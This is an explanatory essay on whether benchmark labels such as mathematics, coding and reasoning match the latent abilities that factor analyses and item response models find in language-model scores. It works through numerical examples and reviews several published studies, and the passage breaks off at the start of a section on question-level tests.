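# Do benchmark categories match the abilities that explain language-model performance?

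## What a benchmark label claims, and how hidden abilities are inferred from scores

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the stored one. Each problem is called an item, and benchmarks range from a few dozen items to many thousands. Because there are hundreds of benchmarks, leaderboards and company reports group them under labels such as mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and safety.

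People then read the label as naming what the score measures, so they take a high score on GSM8K to mean that a model is strong at mathematics. Psychologists call what the label names a construct, meaning an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which test scores justify conclusions about the construct. Those conclusions often go well beyond what the test covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the construct behind GSM8K as multi-step mathematical reasoning, but GSM8K consists of school word problems, and plenty of mathematical reasoning looks nothing like them.

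Their review also shows how often benchmark authors argue for that step. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the construct, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions contested, with several rival meanings or no clear one. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score measures what the label names. Even an author's suggestion that the design better captures users' intentions could count as evidence.

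The labels also don't come from a common scheme. To compare 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) had to do much of the categorizing themselves. They took a short phrase from each benchmark's original paper and grouped phrases that seemed to mean the same thing. For example, they put SGBench's "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis's "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". Some benchmarks also have labeled categories within them. HarmBench, which tests whether adversarial prompts can get harmful output from a model, sorts its prompts into seven categories of harm, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI.

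### What a label can claim

Someone who puts two benchmarks under "coding" could be making any of three claims, and most confusion about benchmark categories comes from treating these claims as the same.

The weakest claim a label such as "coding" makes is that models that do well on one coding benchmark also do well on another. Psychologists call evidence of this agreement convergent validity. A stronger claim is that coding benchmarks agree with one another more closely than they agree with benchmarks under other labels. Evidence of this separation is called discriminant validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows why agreement alone is not enough. Suppose scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, track scores on FrontierMath, a much harder set, but track scores on a history quiz just as closely. The agreement between the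 two mathematics benchmarks is then no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, because the scores might reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

The strongest claim is that abilities can change independently, so a model's coding ability can rise or fall while its mathematical ability stays the same. This is a causal claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, takes its standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid when the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If someone could raise a model's reasoning ability and hold everything else fixed, a valid reasoning score should rise. Such experiments are rarely possible with people, but developers can at least attempt them with language models because they choose the training data and fine-tuning.

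Agreement and separation between benchmarks describe a population of models, and neither settles what would happen within a single model. If every developer improved mathematics and coding at the same pace from one model to the next, the two would correlate almost perfectly across models, but a developer could perhaps still train either without the other. Conversely, scores on two benchmarks may diverge because one is multiple choice and the other requires free text, even though both depend on the same ability. A developer who hopes to add one skill without changing another is assuming that the two can change independently, which correlations across models don't show.

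Desai and colleagues point out that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that one of them is bad, or that their creators meant different but equally defensible things by "reasoning". Some good measures also combine parts that need not correlate. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarize a newborn's condition from five separate signs. A safety label might also cover several things that need not correlate.

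### The score matrix and a worked example

Every method for testing these claims starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark or item. Each entry may be a pass or fail, a fraction of points, or missing. In agent benchmarks, a row usually represents a model plus its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and retry after errors, so the score partly reflects the scaffold. Missing entries follow patterns. In LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming-contest problems, the table covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only about 89% of the cells are filled because older models were tested on earlier, shorter versions.

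Suppose a complete matrix has two mathematics benchmarks, M1 and M2, and two coding benchmarks, C1 and C2. Benchmarks with the same label correlate at 0.79, and benchmarks with different labels correlate at 0.68. The arrangement is artificial, but these values are the median rank correlations that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found within and across categories of real benchmarks.

| | M1 | M2 | C1 | C2 |
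|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| M2 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| C1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 |
| C2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |

Subtracting a column's average and dividing by its standard deviation standardises it, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of a model's two standardised scores, averaged over all the models. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. A rank correlation uses the models' ranks in place of their scores.

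The difference between correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 is smaller than it may seem. If scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random come in the same order on both tests 79% of the time when the correlation is 0.79, and 74% of the time when it is 0.68. So the example passes on agreement but only just passes on separation. The table contains no information about independent change.

### Principal components

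A principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The analyst picks the first component's weights, whose squares must add to 1, so that the sum varies as much as possible across models. The analyst picks the weights of each later component the same way, but it must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There are as many components as benchmarks. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4.

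The largest component weights all four benchmarks equally, at one half each, and its variance is the sum of any row of the table, 1 + 0.79 + 0.68 + 0.68 = 3.15. The second contrasts mathematics with coding, with weights of one half on M1 and M2 and minus one half on C1 and C2, and has variance 1 + 0.79 − 0.68 − 0.68 = 0.43. The remaining two contrast M1 with M2 and C1 with C2, and each has variance 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

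Dividing by 4 gives each component's share of the variance. The overall component accounts for 79%, the mathematics–coding contrast for 11%, and each of the remaining two for 5%. The match between 79% and the correlation of 0.79 is a coincidence. A report could correctly state that one dimension explains nearly four-fifths of the differences between models.

Two rules help decide how many of these components to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning those that carry more variance than a single benchmark contributes. Parallel analysis is more careful, because chance alone can push some eigenvalues above 1. The analyst shuffles each column of the score matrix separately, which destroys any relation between benchmarks, then computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix and repeats this many times. The analyst keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues are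 larger than those of their shuffled counterparts. Krakauer (2026) applies both rules to language-model scores in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

In the example, both rules keep a single component. The contrast's eigenvalue, 0.43, is well below the second eigenvalue that shuffled data would produce. This doesn't show that mathematics and coding are the same ability, because the result depends on the number of benchmarks. If the correlations stay the same and each label has *n* benchmarks, the contrast has an eigenvalue of 0.21 + 0.11*n*. At eight per label it reaches 1.09 and passes the Kaiser rule, even though the models haven't changed. (Parallel analysis would require more than eight unless the sample of models were large.) The number of factors found therefore depends partly on how many tests of each kind somebody happened to collect.

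### Factor analysis, and where the error goes

Principal components summarise scores. Factor analysis tries to explain them, by supposing that a few latent abilities, which nobody observes, produce the scores that everybody does. In the notation that Kearns uses, each model satisfies

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of its benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its latent abilities, L is a table of loadings and e is the error. A loading gives the strength of the link between an ability and a benchmark. Written out for one benchmark with two abilities, the score equals the loading on the first ability times the model's amount of it, plus the same product for the second, plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone. The error covers noise, and also any steady quirk that the benchmark shares with no other, such as an odd answer format.

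If the abilities don't correlate with each other, the equation implies that the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings on each ability, summed over the abilities. An analyst can therefore test a proposed set of loadings by calculating the full correlation table they imply and comparing it with the observed one.

Kearns notes that principal component analysis is close to the same model with the error set to zero. It treats all variance as shared, so the benchmarks' quirks end up in the components. In the example, suppose 0.21 of each benchmark's variance is its own and 0.79 is shared with other benchmarks. The overall component's variance of 3.15 then splits into 2.94 of shared variance and 0.21 of error, so the error has little effect there. The mathematics–coding contrast splits into 0.22 of shared variance and 0.21 of error, so roughly half of what looks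 like a difference between mathematical and coding ability comes from the quirks of the four tests.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher estimates every loading freely and names the factors afterwards, based on the result. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher restricts the model beforehand, for instance by fixing the loadings of coding benchmarks on a mathematics factor at zero, and then checks whether it still reproduces the correlations. Benchmark labels are natural hypotheses to test this way. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmatory analysis to test six competing structures, from fully independent benchmark abilities to a single general ability.

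### One table, several explanations

The simplest hypothesis for the example, a single general ability, comes close to fitting. The best least-squares single factor implies a correlation of about 0.72 between every pair, which is 0.07 too low within labels and 0.04 too high across them. With fifty models, a correlation of that size has a standard error of about 0.07, so researchers might miss the misfit in a small study. But if the table is exact, one general ability is not enough to explain the correlations.

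One candidate is a bifactor model, in which each score depends on a general factor shared by all benchmarks and a narrower group factor for its label. The factors are uncorrelated. Loadings of about 0.82 on the general factor and 0.33 on the group factor reproduce the correlations. Two coding benchmarks share both factors, so their correlation is 0.82² + 0.33², while a coding and a mathematics benchmark share only the general factor, so theirs is 0.82². With unrounded loadings, these come to 0.79 and 0.68. On this account, 68% of the variance in a coding score is general, 21% is specific to the benchmark, and 11% is specific to coding, so a single coding score mostly reflects things other than coding in particular.

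The other candidate has no general factor. It has a mathematical ability and a coding ability, which correlate at 0.86. Each benchmark loads 0.89 on its own ability and zero on the other. Two coding benchmarks then correlate at 0.89², which is 0.79, and a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark correlate at 0.89 × 0.86 × 0.89, which is 0.68.

Both accounts fit perfectly because the loadings in one can be converted into the loadings in the other. Two abilities that correlate at 0.86 can each be rewritten as 0.93 times a common part plus 0.37 times a part of their own. Multiplying these by the benchmark loading of 0.89 gives the bifactor loadings, 0.82 and 0.33. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on validity uses the same arrangement of four tests in two pairs to show that correlations can establish that two abilities go together, but not why. It also warns that in larger studies a bifactor model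 has extra freedom, so it will fit at least as well as correlated abilities by construction, and a slightly better fit is weak evidence that a general ability exists.

There are more solutions where those came from:

| Explanation | Loadings of a mathematics benchmark | Loadings of a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| General factor plus group factors | 0.82 general, 0.33 mathematics | 0.82 general, 0.33 coding |
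| Two abilities correlating at 0.86 | 0.89 mathematics, 0 coding | 0 mathematics, 0.89 coding |
| Overall level plus a contrast | 0.86 level, +0.23 contrast | 0.86 level, −0.23 contrast |
| Two uncorrelated abilities, A and B | 0.77 on A, 0.44 on B | 0.44 on A, 0.77 on B |

Every row reproduces 0.79 and 0.68, apart from rounding. The last two rows differ by a rotation, and the picture behind the word is worth having. Draw each benchmark as an arrow from a common origin, with its loadings as coordinates. The lengths of two arrows and the angle between them fix the correlation between the benchmarks. The axes are only there to describe the arrows. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and all the loadings change, while the arrows, the angles and the fit stay exactly as they were. (The row with two correlated abilities comes from letting the axes meet at an angle other than 90 degrees.)

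The same table of scores can be interpreted in very different ways. In one interpretation, models have an overall level of ability and lean slightly towards mathematics or code. In another, there are two unrelated abilities, and every benchmark needs some of both. To choose between them, an analyst has to add a criterion, such as a preference for solutions in which each benchmark loads heavily on as few factors as possible. Such a preference can be sensible, but analysts cannot identify the abilities from the scores alone.

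The choice of axes is not the only reason a factor's name can mislead. The same chapter describes a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores are stable and pass every internal check, but the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. If both coding benchmarks in the example had drawn on that site, the coding factor would have appeared with the same loading of 0.33, but it would have reflected whether a model had been trained on the tutorials.

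### From whole benchmarks to single questions

A benchmark average hides which items a model got right. Item response theory (IRT) works with the separate answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe its models as latent factor models for categorical responses, which for most benchmarks means right or wrong. A right-or-wrong answer can't equal a weighted sum of abilities plus error, so the model predicts the chance of a right answer instead. The common two-parameter version is

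P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. A model one unit above the difficulty passes an item with discrimination 1.5 about 82% of the time, and an item with discrimination 0.5 only 62% of the time. The second item tells an evaluator much less about who is able and who isn't. For multiple-choice questions a third parameter can put a floor under the curve, since a model that knows nothing will still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time.

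If every item has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, in which the number of right answers contains as much information about ability as the full pattern of answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a third chapter of the textbook, concludes that the plain average reported on leaderboards makes sense as a summary of ability only if the Rasch model holds, which hardly anyone checks. The formula also assumes that, once ability is fixed, passing one item has no bearing on passing another. Several questions about one reading passage can break that assumption, because a model that misreads the passage will miss them all.

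A single θ rules out specialists. Suppose model A is strong in mathematics and weak in coding, and model B is the other way round. With positive discriminations the two-parameter formula must favour the same model on every item, whatever the subject. Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

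Here d sets the overall difficulty. Suppose a mathematics item has a discrimination of 1.2 for mathematics and 0.3 for coding, with d at zero. If A is one unit above average in mathematics and one below in coding, it passes 71% of the time. B, which is one unit below average in mathematics and one above in coding, passes 29% of the time. On a coding item with the two discriminations swapped, A passes 29% of the time and B passes 71%.

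Item-level data give an analyst far more information than six correlations among four benchmarks, including evidence on whether the items within one benchmark measure the same ability. But the analyst can still rotate the axes of ability, because rotating the item discriminations with them leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

### The human precedent

Psychologists have argued about this since Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. He attributed this to one general factor, *g*, plus something specific to each test. The pattern has held up. Krakauer reports that the first principal component of a set of human tests usually explains 40–60% of the variance, well below the 79% in the four-benchmark example.

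Spearman's theory can be checked with any four tests. If one common factor is enough to explain their correlations, then multiplying the correlation between two of the tests by the correlation between the other two must give the same product however the tests are paired. In the example, the two within-label correlations multiply to 0.62 and two of the cross-label ones to 0.46, so the check fails. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Louis Thurstone (1934) complained that after such failures, researchers who wanted to prove *g* blamed the tests, and those who wanted to disprove it announced that there was no *g*. He thought both were wrong, because a failed check shows only that more than one common factor is needed, and one of them might still be intelligence.

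Thurstone thought the mind has several abilities, which may depend on one another. He accepted that when all tests correlate positively, it is reasonable to postulate a conspicuous common factor, but he objected that the factor's definition changes with the choice of tests. The four benchmarks illustrate his objection. If we add six more coding benchmarks with the same correlations, the loading of a mathematics benchmark on the first component falls from 0.89 to 0.82, while the coding loadings rise slightly to 0.90. The "general" component moves towards coding because the set now contains more coding tests. Thurstone compared asking how many factors there really are to asking how many forces really move a particle, when a physicist may split one motion along as many axes as is convenient.

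Godfrey Thomson had raised a different objection in 1916. If the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes and each test uses many of them, two tests will correlate simply because they share some processes. If each of the four benchmarks used 1,000 equally important processes, sharing 790 with a benchmark under the same label and 680 with one under a different label, the correlations would be exactly 0.79 and 0.68. Factor analysis would find a large general factor, but no single process would correspond to it. Krakauer separates two ideas that people tend to confuse when they use the word *g*. One is a statistical regularity in the scores, which Thomson could accept, and the other is a single mental capacity that causes it, which he denied.

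These accounts fit the same table of correlations but predict different results from training a model on mathematics. If the training raises a general ability, coding scores rise as much as mathematics scores. If it raises a separate mathematical ability, coding scores don't change. If Thomson's account is right and the training equally improves all 1,000 processes behind a mathematics benchmark, coding scores rise 68% as much, because the coding benchmark shares 68% of those processes.

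## Correlations among whole-benchmark scores

Much of the evidence on benchmark labels comes from factor analyses of public leaderboards, because anyone can run them without training or querying a model. The studies below cover from 29 to 591 models. They agree that scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, but their estimates of how many abilities lie behind the scores range from one to eight.

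### How closely benchmarks agree

The median correlations behind the four-benchmark example, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, come from a matrix that Epoch AI computes from its collection of benchmark results. Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". In one sentence of its notes, Epoch reverses the two figures, almost certainly by mistake, because in its summary it labels them explicitly and describes agreement across categories as nearly as high as agreement within them. Epoch also counts 17 benchmarks in the summary and 15 in the notes, so the medians come from either 136 pairs or 105.

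These medians are based on limited data. Two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included in the matrix. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Many pairs may share more models, but Epoch warns that the estimates rest on few observations and that the models are not a random sample.

Correlations also depend on the range of models tested. Epoch's example is the time-horizon benchmark from METR, an evaluation group, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Its scores run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, Epoch's overall median.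 Among a subset of models whose scores on the first benchmark are half as spread out, the standard formula for restricted range gives a correlation of only 0.47. A new benchmark can therefore seem to measure something different merely because developers have run it only on recent models.

Older models show a similar pattern. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used scores from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56. Before looking for factors, Burnell, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require. Tasks with the same label generally correlated most strongly, which is some evidence that the abilities are separate.

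For comparison, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation among human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Language models as a group look slightly less specialised than people, at least on the tests researchers have chosen to give them.

### One factor, three or eight

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) factor-analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. They retained one factor, based on parallel analysis, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of them. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure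 the same thing.

Ilić and Gignac started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, which many intelligence researchers use. It places about 16 broad abilities under one general ability. They picked 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific domains. One of the three fluid reasoning tests was HellaSwag, in which a language model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scenario.

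If the human categories applied to language models, the tests should have formed four groups beneath a general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor but only one narrower factor, which combined domain knowledge with reading and writing. Neither fluid reasoning nor quantitative knowledge formed a separate group. Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" because the scores may reflect what models have learned rather than anything like intelligence.

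Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor. The comparative fit index, which is 1 when a model reproduces the correlations perfectly, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The RMSEA, which rises as the fit worsens, was 0.26; a common upper limit is 0.08. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to their small sample of language models. That is a fair explanation, but the fit would also be poor if three factors were the wrong description. They repeated the work with a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with few language models, and again found three factors with mostly the same tasks in each.

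At the other end, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and found eight factors. They call them skills:

- general language understanding
- entailment and bias (entailment means that one sentence follows from another)
- long-document comprehension
- instruction following and generation
- question answering in specialist domains
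- social and ethical judgment
- precision and fidelity, meaning exact adherence to a reference answer, a number or a fact
- graduate-level reasoning

They argue that a single ranking hides these differences. Two models had nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena (1322 and 1316), where people vote for the better of two answers, but they had clearly different profiles across the eight skills.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looks for components, using the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The first principal component explains about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks with the largest weights, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component is only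 slightly larger than parallel analysis gives for random data, and the rest look like noise.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method and rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29, from 2020 to 2023 | 27 HELM tasks | Exploratory factor analysis with correlated factors; Hull method | Three: comprehension, language modelling, reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, chosen for four human abilities | Factor analysis | A general factor, plus one for knowledge with reading and writing |
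| Maimon and colleagues | 60, all instruction-tuned | 44 tasks | Exploratory factor analysis with uncorrelated factors; Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | Eight skills |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 popular benchmarks | Exploratory factor analysis; parallel analysis | One general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components; parallel analysis | One clear component, one borderline |

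### Why the counts differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which is strict. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which sets the cutoff where further factors no longer improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance. In the four-benchmark example, an 85% rule would keep two components, while the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis keep one.

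The Kaiser rule also tends to keep too many factors when a table has almost as many benchmarks as models. If 60 models had random scores on 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance. Real scores produce fewer such eigenvalues, because a strong common factor leaves less variance for the others, but parallel analysis might well have kept fewer than eight factors. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and interpretability, and report that the structure is stable when they change the tasks or the models.

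The choice of benchmarks limits which factors any rule can find. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their 27 tasks tested language modelling. Haznitrama and colleagues used only ten benchmarks, selected because they had scores for more than 100 models, which favours the ones every developer reports. An ability that only one of those ten benchmarks requires counts as part of that benchmark's error and can't appear as a factor.

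The factors a study finds depend on the models tested as well as the benchmarks. Some of the 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' study had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and others had not. The tuned models tended to do worse on the language-modelling factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on the reasoning factor (0.44), so some of the separation between the two factors reflects a training step that only part of the sample had received. Maimon and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their data could not show this contrast.

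Near-copies of the same model could also distort the results. Of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, 21 came from three developers (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21). Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and many of these were slight variants of one another. They removed near-duplicates by clustering, dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then compared names and sizes, which left 591 models. Looser filters left 1,599 or 2,415 models and gave very similar results, so their general factor depends little on how strictly they filtered.

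Researchers also have to handle missing scores. Burnell and colleagues left out several HELM tasks that had scores for too few models. Epoch instead estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar results. For a Claude model, those five may often include other Claude models, so the estimates could make one developer's models look more alike than they are. This matters because one component separates models by developer.

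Rotation accounts for some of the rest. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so anything that raises all scores at once has to go into one of the eight or be spread among them. Burnell and colleagues allowed correlations, and found 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. A single general factor with loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling would reproduce those numbers, because multiplying any two loadings gives the matching correlation. Three positive correlations can often be explained this way, so the calculation is no evidence for a general factor, but it does show that "three factors" and "one general factor" can both be fair descriptions of the same scores.

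Even the cleanest one-factor result shows only that one number summarises most of the differences among these models on these tests. The models may still have more than one ability, because factor analysis works only on differences between models. If every model has some ability to the same degree, that ability adds no variance and can't become a factor, however heavily the tasks depend on it. For example, all 156 models in Haznitrama and colleagues' sample presumably need a good grasp of English grammar to pass any of the ten benchmarks, but grammar will not show up as a factor if none of them lacks it. Correlations also can't distinguish a single ability from many separate ones that developers improve together, as Epoch points out.

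### Whether the factors follow the labels

HELM groups its tasks under its own headings, which can be compared directly with Burnell and colleagues' factor loadings. Eight of the 27 tasks come under "reasoning". Four of them, GSM8K, MATH and two sets of pattern puzzles, have loadings of 0.74 or more on the reasoning factor. The other four fit much less well. Questions from the American law school admission test load at only 0.46. A legal task called LegalSupport loads about equally on reasoning and comprehension. The two tests of deductive reasoning, bAbI and Dyck, are spread over all three factors, with no loading above 0.45. Of the eight "question answering" tasks, six load mainly on comprehension, while TruthfulQA and MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, load mainly on reasoning.

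Language modelling is the only heading that closely matches a factor. All four of its tasks load on that factor at 0.80 or higher. But at least three of them are scored by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and no task under another heading is scored this way, so the factor could reflect the scoring method as much as the ability.

The harm-related tests are the most striking mismatch. BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, and CivilComments, which checks whether it can recognise toxic comments, load on the reasoning factor at 1.01 and 0.83, alongside GSM8K at 0.96. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, loads at 1.03. Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ and TruthfulQA require a model to work out the answer on the spot rather than rely on stored associations. That may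 be right, but the correlations would look the same if instruction tuning had improved both kinds of score in the same models. Either way, ranking these 29 models by BBQ score would largely rank them by how well they did at mathematics and puzzles, rather than by bias alone.

Maimon and colleagues found similar mismatches in newer models. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering benchmarks, but GPQA belongs to the graduate-level reasoning factor and TriviaQA to the long-document comprehension factor. MNLI and QNLI, two entailment tests from the same suite, also belong to different factors. A mathematics test shares the precision factor with SQuALity, a summarisation task. Maimon and colleagues say this is because both depend on getting details exactly right.

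Some of these groupings may have little to do with ability. A test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing shares a factor with a test on legal contracts, and Maimon and colleagues suspect this is because both are fairly easy. Psychometricians know this problem well. When tests are easy, most models score near the top and only the weakest fall behind, so the tests correlate whatever their subject. The analysis then produces a factor that reflects easiness.

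Epoch's second component matches the category labels even less closely, because it splits both the mathematics and the coding benchmarks. Agent benchmarks, in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays a factory-building game, account for about 54% of the component's squared weights, and their weights are all positive. Two vision benchmarks with negative weights account for about 20%. The hardest tier of FrontierMath also has a negative weight, but no other mathematics benchmark is among those with the largest weights. Neither is SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing software bugs.

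The post's author first described the pattern as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague saw the same numbers and said "it's Claude". The five models highest on the component are all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The second description is more useful because it suggests a cause, which is that Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. However, the component is borderline, and the models named are from 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe current ones.

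The Claude example also shows how much the interpretation of a factor depends on who names it. Burnell and colleagues named their factors using the first author's notes on what each task required. Maimon and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, summaries of the top tasks for each factor and asked for names. They report that the names are consistent across judge models and prompts. But judges can easily agree when they all see the same task descriptions. If a factor reflects easiness, answer format or one company's training priorities, a judge who knows only what the tasks are about can't tell. Naming factors from task descriptions also reintroduces the benchmark labels, which the analysis has just found to fit badly.

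### Tests written for people

Words such as "reasoning" and "comprehension" come from the study of people, as do many of the tests given to language models. *Position* (2025) argues against interpreting a model's results on these tests as we would a person's. Researchers calibrated the tests on human populations, so the loadings that link a question to an ability hold for people but may not hold for language models. Without comparable loadings, a model's score doesn't have its usual meaning and may not predict what the model does elsewhere. The ability itself may not apply to models either, since psychologists derived it from studying creatures with bodies and social lives.

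*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) compared how often people and models correctly answered each of 828 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The study tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models in 12 configurations. The rank correlation between people and models was 0.40. A simulation predicted about 0.63 if the two groups differed only in overall level on one shared scale. So people and models differ in which questions are hard for them, as well as in overall skill. When models answered wrongly, they picked the most common human wrong answer no more often than the study's baseline for plausible errors predicted.

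This is moderate evidence. The 12 configurations come from only four models, and all 12 configurations answered the same 668 questions correctly, so only 160 questions could provide information about what models find hard. But the simulation makes the result stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.40 alone. An exam section that is coherent for human candidates could still mix easy and hard material for a model.

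Psychometricians usually find the questions responsible with a method called differential item functioning. It flags a question when two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of getting it right. Testing bodies use it to detect bias between demographic groups. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies it to human learners and six chatbots on a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examine the flagged questions for features that make them unusually easy or hard for a chatbot.

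Haznitrama and colleagues took a different approach. Having found one general factor in standard benchmarks, they adapted three tests that psychologists use to isolate basic abilities in people:

- **Raven's matrices**, in which the test-taker works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern, for abstract reasoning
- **Spatial working memory**, a search for hidden tokens that penalises reopening boxes already known to be empty
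- **Wisconsin card sorting**, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, for cognitive flexibility

They ran the tests on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so the two share about three-quarters of their variance, and the new test mostly ranks models as the old ones did. The image version of Raven's matrices was the exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the benchmark average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. A separate ability should produce this pattern, and the result would be important if the sample were larger. But the 0.87 comes from six models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, the interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.57 to 0.68.

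The other two tests did worse. Each should have correlated with an outside benchmark that requires the same ability, but spatial working memory reached only 0.43 and card sorting 0.24, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Haznitrama and colleagues reply that the outside benchmarks are less demanding than their own tests. That is possible, but the correlations still give little support to the claim that these two tests isolate a distinct ability.

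Scores also depended heavily on the form of the test. People got about 81% right on the image version of Raven's matrices and only 43–44% on the text version, while models generally did better on text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the two versions should measure the same thing, because fluid intelligence doesn't depend on the medium. Changing the answer format had large effects too. On the text puzzles with eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When the models had to write out the answer, GPT-5 rose to 60.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 38.5%.

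## Question-level tests of benchmark categories

An average score can't show whether a benchmark's questions test the same ability. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is usually labeled a reasoning benchmark. It collects 23 tasks from a larger suite because they were the hardest ones there, and they range from working out who is lying to judging what caused an event. Two models could both score 50% on it by passing different tasks.

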